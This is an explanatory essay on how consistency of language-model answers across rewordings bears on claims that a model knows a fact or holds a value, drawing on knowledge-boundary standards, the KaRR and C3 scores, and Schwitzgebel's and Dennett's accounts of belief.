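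Models also give incoherent answers when asked for numbers instead of choices between options. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements of a person's preferences for flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function could reproduce the answers.

### What separates stable from unstable choices

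Choices seem most stable when one option is strongly preferred to the other. In an example from Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o chose $10,000 over a car, and a car over $1,000, in either order. When the choice was between a car and $3,000, it picked whichever option was labeled "A". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. Combining both orders then gives each option 50%, which improved the fit of the utility models. It also removes the effect of order from the results, but someone who asks the question once would still get an answer that depends on order.

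A choice that survives rewording can still depend heavily on how much the model thinks before answering. In ProtectionBench, rewording had no detectable effect on how often Kimi K3 put the living being first, but raising its thinking from the lowest to the highest setting cut that rate from 17% to 5%. MiniMax M3's rate fell from 44% with thinking disabled to 5% when the model could adapt how much it thought.

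#### Training on explicit norms

Training on explicit norms, such as "protect people before property", might also make some choices stable. This is a conjecture, because none of these studies varied such training and then measured how much rewording changed the model's choices.

Li and colleagues edited the thinking text of four models. Adding a sentence that said protecting the living being should take priority over property raised the share of choices for the living being by 19–38 points, compared with adding a neutral sentence. When three Qwen models had written such a rule themselves, replacing it with a neutral sentence lowered the share by 10–15 points. A norm in the thinking text can therefore change a choice, but these results don't show where the tendency to favor the living being came from.

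In two sizes of Qwen3.5, explanations changed much more than choices after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave safely. The share of choices for the living being went from 28.3% to 31.6% in the smaller model and from 33.3% to 37.0% in the larger one, but neither change was statistically reliable. Among matched choices for the living being, the share justified mainly by a general rule rose from 33% to 79% in the smaller model and from 52% to 86% in the larger one. Post-training was apparently not needed for the choice itself, although the models could have learned the norm from ordinary text during pretraining.

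The results from Moore and colleagues fit the conjecture better. After fine-tuning, Llama 3's inconsistency across related questions fell from about 0.1 to nearly 0 on women's rights but rose from about 0.2 to 0.4 on euthanasia. Fine-tuning may have taught the model a clear position on women's rights but not on euthanasia. Or it may only have made the model more confident in its answers, which would lower inconsistency on topics where the model keeps to one side and raise it where the model changes sides. Moore and colleagues could not examine the fine-tuning data to find out.

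## When consistency justifies saying that a model knows or values something

Giving the same answer under many wordings is some evidence that a model knows or values something, and changing the answer is some evidence against it. Either conclusion also depends on how many right answers count as knowing, what a belief is, and what else could have produced the answers.

Suppose we ask a model in four different ways where Anne Redpath died, and it answers Edinburgh, which is correct, three times and London once.

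### Standards for knowing a fact

Under an existential standard, a model knows a fact if it can answer correctly under at least one wording. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) uses this standard to decide which facts fall inside a model's "knowledge boundary". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) note in *Defining Knowledge* that many studies relied on the same standard by testing each fact with a single fill-in-the-blank sentence.

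Under a universal standard, a model knows a fact only if it answers correctly under every wording. A graded standard is based on the share of wordings that get a right answer, sometimes with a threshold for calling the fact known.

| Standard | Verdict on three out of four | Effect of testing more wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Existential | The model knows the fact | Easier to pass |
| Universal | The model does not know the fact | Harder to pass |
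| Graded | 75% | A more precise rate |

A model can pass the existential standard just because the researcher tried many wordings. If it had an independent 5% chance of naming Edinburgh under each wording, it would pass 19% of the time with four wordings and 64% of the time with twenty. The graded standard avoids this problem, but four wordings are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. If they were a random sample of all reasonable wordings, a 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 99%.

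How consistent a model's answers must be before we say it knows or values something depends on the purpose. Someone checking whether a model has memorised a private address needs to know whether any wording reveals it, because one is enough to cause harm. A user who will ask once, in untested words, needs the model to answer correctly under almost any wording.

Researchers must also define what counts as a right answer. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary* requires the probability of the correct answer to exceed a threshold between 0.5 and 1. A model that assigns a probability of 0.44 to the correct answer, Edinburgh, and 0.41 to London would output Edinburgh under greedy decoding but fail this test.

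*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes facts like the one about Redpath as residing in the model's parameters but being sensitive to the form of the prompt. Three right answers don't establish that, because the model could have guessed. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, developed a graded score called KaRR that allows for guessing. It compares the probability of the right answer with its probability when the prompt leaves the relation or the subject open:

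KaRR = √((P(answer given subject and relation) ÷ P(answer given subject)) × (P(answer given subject and relation) ÷ P(answer given relation)))

Suppose a model gives Edinburgh a probability of 0.44 when asked where Redpath died, 0.11 across sentences about Redpath that express various relations, and 0.02 when asked where people in general died. Dividing the first probability by each of the other two gives ratios of 4 and 22, so KaRR is about 9.4. If a model gave London the same probability for everyone, the second ratio would be 1 even for a person who did die there.

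On 410 facts, KaRR correlated with human assessments at 0.43, compared with 0.22 for ParaRel's method. KaRR doesn't rule out every kind of guess, since a French-sounding name would still raise the second ratio for "French" as a person's native language.

#### Related facts

Stricter definitions of knowledge also cover what follows from a fact. Fierro and colleagues turned five philosophical definitions into tests for models. One definition requires a model to believe a true statement and everything it implies, and to believe nothing that contradicts it.

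Llama 3 8B agreed that platypuses are mammals, and it also answered that they have fur and lay eggs. But it answered that mammals do not lay eggs, which would mean that platypuses aren't mammals, so it failed the stricter test of consistency. It passed a looser test that requires related beliefs to be right only most of the time. The failure on the stricter test depends on reading "mammals do not lay eggs" as a rule without exceptions. Many people who know about platypuses would say the same thing as a generalisation.

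Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% said the language models of 2024 did not know anything and 11% said they did. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. The definition philosophers liked best requires a belief to come from a process that aims at the truth. Under this definition, a lucky guess from a person's name would not count as knowledge, even if the model gave the same answer however the question was worded.

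### What a belief might be

Four of the five definitions treat knowledge as a kind of belief, so applying them to a model requires some account of what a belief is.

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) argues that to believe something is to fit a pattern of dispositions. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, look there when they want a beer, and feel surprised to find it gone. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. The more of them a person has, and the more central they are, the more accurate it is to say that the person has the belief.

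This account allows for cases in between. Schwitzgebel describes Ellen, a student who sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet correctly treats words such as "anarquista" as masculine when speaking of a man. She confidently follows the rule in some situations and confidently departs from it in others, which is different from being 60% sure of it, and there is no further fact about what she really believes. By the same reasoning, a full description of when a model says Edinburgh and when it says London would include everything there is to know about its belief.

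Schwitzgebel's pattern includes conscious experiences, such as the feeling of surprise. A model without consciousness could fit only part of it.

#### Belief as the best prediction

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that a believer is any system for which people can reliably predict a wide range of behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this view, the system has a particular belief if the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour includes that belief.

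Dennett considers the objection that this would make a lectern a believer. Someone could say that the lectern thinks it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and then correctly predict that it won't move. But everyone already knew it wouldn't move, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power.

If we assume that the model in the example believes Redpath died in Edinburgh, we can predict three of its four answers. The rule "London for one wording and Edinburgh for the rest" fits all four, but it doesn't help us predict the model's answers to other questions, such as which country Redpath died in or which cities to include in a tour of places from the painter's life. If those answers fit Edinburgh, the belief is still the better interpretation.

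Smolin and Wilder (2026) put a similar idea to the test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, 16 prompts asked for probabilities, ratings or decisions. Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For yes-or-no decisions, they used this formula:

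log odds of choosing yes = *a* + *b* × log odds of *z*

*a* and *b* depend on the prompt, and *b* is always positive, so a stronger belief makes "yes" more likely. Smolin and Wilder inferred the hidden number *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order about 80–95% of the time. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement.

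The lectern objection doesn't apply here, because the inferred beliefs of the strongest models also predicted decisions in areas and formats that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula. However, every prompt supplied the evidence about the case, so the result only concerns judgements from evidence. A model could do well on this test even if its memory of Redpath were brittle.

#### Belief as an internal representation

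Schwitzgebel calls accounts like his "superficial" because they identify belief with surface patterns. Moore (2023), a critic of Schwitzgebel, explains in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that "deep" accounts identify belief with whatever causes those patterns.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for such a cause in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They propose four requirements for a pattern of activations to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

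- **Accuracy:** it marks statements correctly on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** its marks fit together logically and stay the same when a statement is rephrased.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output.

Accuracy alone isn't enough, because a probe can pick up something that merely coincides with truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein retested a probe that had been over 80% accurate on common facts, and its accuracy fell to 40–60% after they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence alone isn't enough either, because a probe could be tracking another property that is just as coherent, such as what most Westerners believe.

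A researcher can test whether a model uses a representation by altering the corresponding activations and seeing whether the output changes to match. For example, a model might recommend an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If the researcher changes the model's representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation.

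This approach could show whether the instability in the Redpath example is in the model's representation or only in its answers. If the activations marked "Redpath died in Edinburgh" as true under all four wordings, the model would have a coherent representation that it failed to use once. If the mark changed along with the answer, the representation would be unstable. Truth probes can't yet distinguish these cases reliably, because their scores may also fall when the information moves to a different part of the activations.

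Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that researchers could find stable beliefs in language models from behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder's results for strong models weaken that doubt, at least for decisions based on evidence in the prompt.

### From changing answers to "no stable belief"

The argument from brittleness has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model with a stable belief about a fact gives the same answer whenever a prompt asks for that fact.
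2. The wordings in the test all ask for the same fact.
3. The model gives different answers to them.
4. Therefore, the model has no stable belief about the fact.

Different wordings of a prompt may not all test the same fact. "Anne Redpath's life ended in" could continue with "poverty" as well as with a city. A paraphrase can also require extra knowledge. In an example from Dong and colleagues, Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, correctly gave William Shakespeare's job as playwright but answered "boatman" when the prompt called him the "Swan of Avon". The model may not have known the nickname, in which case its belief about Shakespeare hadn't changed.

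The first premise is also too strong, because a stable belief may not always show in behavior. Schwitzgebel calls such failures excused when something consistent with the belief explains them. A man who doesn't want to share his beer may deny having any while still believing there is some in his fridge. Some excuses also apply to models. For example, a model that would have written a name may not do so because it was told to answer with a single letter.

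Failed recall is a less complete excuse for a wrong answer. Schwitzgebel would recognise the last names of many college acquaintances but couldn't produce them unprompted, much as the models in WikiProfile encoded facts that they couldn't recall. A person in that position usually says "I can't remember", but a model that confidently answers London has asserted something incompatible with believing that the answer is Edinburgh. To show that only recall had failed, a researcher would need evidence that the model answers Edinburgh when it thinks first or receives more context, and that it rejects London when asked directly.

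Different answers can also come from the same belief. Smolin and Wilder presented equivalent decisions as a probability threshold, as penalties for two kinds of error, and as a bet. For example, acting when the chance is above one in three is equivalent to accepting a bet that pays two to one. Weaker models often required a higher probability before they would bet. Their answers still rose and fell with the inferred belief, so the framing could have changed the probability at which they acted without changing the belief itself. These framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models.

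People contradict themselves too. Schwitzgebel describes Geraldine, who sincerely denies that her son smokes marijuana but feels suspicious whenever he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. If inconsistency ruled out stable beliefs, people wouldn't have them either. But this comparison supports attributing beliefs to models only if they are about as consistent as people. If cases like Geraldine's were the norm, Schwitzgebel writes, the patterns that define beliefs would have little purpose. BERT-large gave different answers to 56% of pairs of wordings about who owns something, so saying that it had beliefs about ownership would do little to predict its answers. Saying so would be useful for a newer model that changes its answer on only a few percent of questions.

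Brittleness therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the original argument. If a model's answer changes between wordings that mean the same thing, and no mitigating factor explains the change, then its answer to one wording is poor evidence of how it will treat that fact in other contexts.

### From a constant answer to knowledge

The reverse argument is that a model knows where Redpath died because it answers Edinburgh every time. This argument fails if the model would have given the same answer had Redpath died somewhere else.

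The answer could be a default for Scottish painters or for people in general. It could be a guess from the name, like GPT-2 XL's consistent answer that Serok Nuvrome, an invented person, was a citizen of Ukraine. Or it could be a stable error, as when BERT-large attributed Yahoo! Messenger to Microsoft under every wording. More paraphrases don't help rule out any of these, because every paraphrase keeps the same subject and question.

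Asking about different painters who died elsewhere shows whether the model is giving a default answer, and asking about an invented painter with a similar name shows whether it is guessing from the name. If the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, only checking it against an independent source will reveal the error.

Consistency can still count as evidence. How much it counts depends on how often wrong answers are consistent too:

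odds of knowing after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if the model knows ÷ chance of agreement if it does not)

As a rough illustration, BERT-large can be counted as knowing a fact if it answers correctly under at least one template. By that definition, it knew 65.7% of facts. Two wordings produced the same answer 65.2% of the time for those facts and 48.1% of the time for the rest, a ratio of about 1.36. Agreement between two wordings would therefore raise the probability that BERT-large knew the fact only from 66% to 72%.

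#### Added context compared with paraphrasing

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested whether another kind of consistency is a better guide to correctness. They left the question unchanged and put a sentence before it that was on the same topic but meant to give no hint of the answer. For example, one prompt begins with the statement that artists can release an EP at any point in their careers, then asks which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019.

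They collected 30 replies to each question with such sentences and 30 without, then measured how far the two sets of answers differed. Their score, cross-contextual consistency or C3, is:

C3 = 1 − distance between the answers with and without added context

The table compares C3 with agreement between repeated replies to the same prompt and agreement across paraphrases. It gives the AUC for each measure, averaged over 16 models. The AUC here is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one.

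| Test | Added context (C3) | Repeated prompt | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| MMLU high-school statistics | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| FActScore (facts in long answers) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

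C3 did best on all six tests, although it beat repetition by only one or two points on two of them. By a measure that focuses on finding wrong answers, however, C3 scored 0.70 on FActScore, below paraphrases (0.72) and repetition (0.73).

On every test, paraphrasing did worse than repeating the prompt. Wu and colleagues attribute this to models changing the meaning of a question when they paraphrase it. If so, strictly checked paraphrases might do better, but the study didn't test them.

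C3 does not cleanly separate the effect of context from random variation. In principle, a model that answered Edinburgh half the time and London half the time, with or without the added sentence, would get a perfect score, because the two distributions are identical. But two sets of 30 replies will differ somewhat by chance, and differ more when the answers are erratic. So part of C3's success may come from the same random variation that repetition measures.

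The score also can't identify stable errors. On high-school statistics, where the score did little better than chance, Wu and colleagues found a cluster of questions that models answered consistently but wrongly. They call these questions "biased", a relative label that means only that consistency was above the median and accuracy below it.

### Values

Consistency can't be evidence that a model's values are correct, because there are no agreed answers to compare them with. The accuracy requirement doesn't help either, because Herrmann and Levinstein exclude disputed claims, such as "humans have free will", from tests of accuracy. Researchers can still test coherence, because they can check whether answers fit together without knowing which are right.

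Schwitzgebel's account extends most naturally to values. *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel, 2013) argues that having an attitude of any kind mainly means being apt to behave in ways that people regard as typical of it. A model that valued honesty would endorse it in a questionnaire, admit its own mistakes and decline to write a deceptive advertisement. The questionnaire tests only one of many such dispositions. The models that Zhou and Ackerman tested had coherent preferences between outcomes but wrote no better when a preferred outcome was at stake, so they lacked some of the behavior typical of valuing an outcome.

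Context can also justify a different answer. Schwitzgebel imagines someone who sometimes greatly enjoys ice cream and sometimes detests it. If they detest it only when grieving or already full of sweets, there is no puzzle about whether they like ice cream. Without such an explanation, the question may have no definite answer.

A model might recommend blunt criticism to an editor and gentle words to someone in mourning without changing its values. When a model's answers differ, it helps to ask whether the difference between the prompts would give someone with those values a reason to answer differently. Grief, the stakes and the number of people affected could all be reasons, but the order of the options could not, nor could asking for the model's "view" instead of its "thoughts".

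Forced choices can also make an attitude look more precise than it is. In Dennett's example, a customer asks for baked beans and hears the reply "Yes sir. How many?" The customer could name a number, but it would be a mistake to infer that he had already wanted exactly that many. Likewise, a model that has to pick "agree" or "strongly agree" may have no prior leaning that matches either one.

The existential standard is useless for values because a model that supports a wealth tax under one wording and opposes it under another would count as holding both positions. The universal standard is too strict unless the wordings exclude every change that could be a legitimate reason to answer differently. That leaves a graded claim about how often the model took a position, in which contexts, and which changes reversed it.

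### What a claim should report

Two very different models could each get three answers right out of four, and a researcher who collects only one reply per wording can't tell them apart. Suppose the researcher instead asks for Redpath's place of death ten times under each of the four wordings.

| Wording | Model A says Edinburgh | Model B says Edinburgh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
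| 2 | 10 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
| 3 | 1 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
| 4 | 8 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |

Both models are right 70% of the time. If these rates were exact, one reply per wording would give exactly three right answers 67% of the time for model A and 41% for model B.

The variance in whether a reply is right splits into two parts. Let *p* be the share of right answers under a wording:

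sampling variance = average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the wordings

wording variance = average of (*p* − overall share)² over the wordings

For model A, the sampling variance is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 4 = 0.085, and the wording variance is (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.01) ÷ 4 = 0.125. They add up to 0.21, the total variance for a success rate of 70% (0.7 × 0.3), so wording accounts for about 60% of it. For model B, the sampling variance is 0.21 and the wording variance is zero, so its answers are equally uncertain under every wording.

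Ten replies give only a rough estimate of each share, and the errors slightly inflate the wording variance. Correcting for this lowers wording's contribution to model A's total variance from 60% to about 56%.

Running each wording more times cannot make up for using too few wordings. If the four wordings were a random sample, the standard error of model A's 70% would be about 20 percentage points. Nearly all of that error comes from the difference between wording 3 and the others, so a thousand replies to each wording would hardly reduce it. A report should therefore state how many wordings the researcher used, who or what wrote them, and how the researcher checked that they meant the same thing.

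For models that reason before answering, each run needs to include new reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A researcher who reused one piece of reasoning and repeated only the final answer would miss that half.

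The results should also show how consistent the answers to each item are across rewordings, since an average can stay stable while individual answers change. For values, the report should separate a change in the strength of agreement from a switch between agreement and disagreement.

Finally, a claim about what a model knows or values should cover only what the questions tested. *Beyond Questions* notes that fixed questions can reveal only the knowledge that test designers thought to ask about, so it asks models to list everything they know about a subject. Results varied little from run to run, but they still depended on the prompt. When it required facts to follow a standard scheme, the models' facts were more accurate, but the models omitted more of the expected ones.

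A careful claim about model A would be that, in English and sampled at temperature 1, it named Edinburgh as Anne Redpath's place of death in 28 of 40 replies, and that Edinburgh was the usual answer under three of four hand-checked wordings and rare under the fourth.
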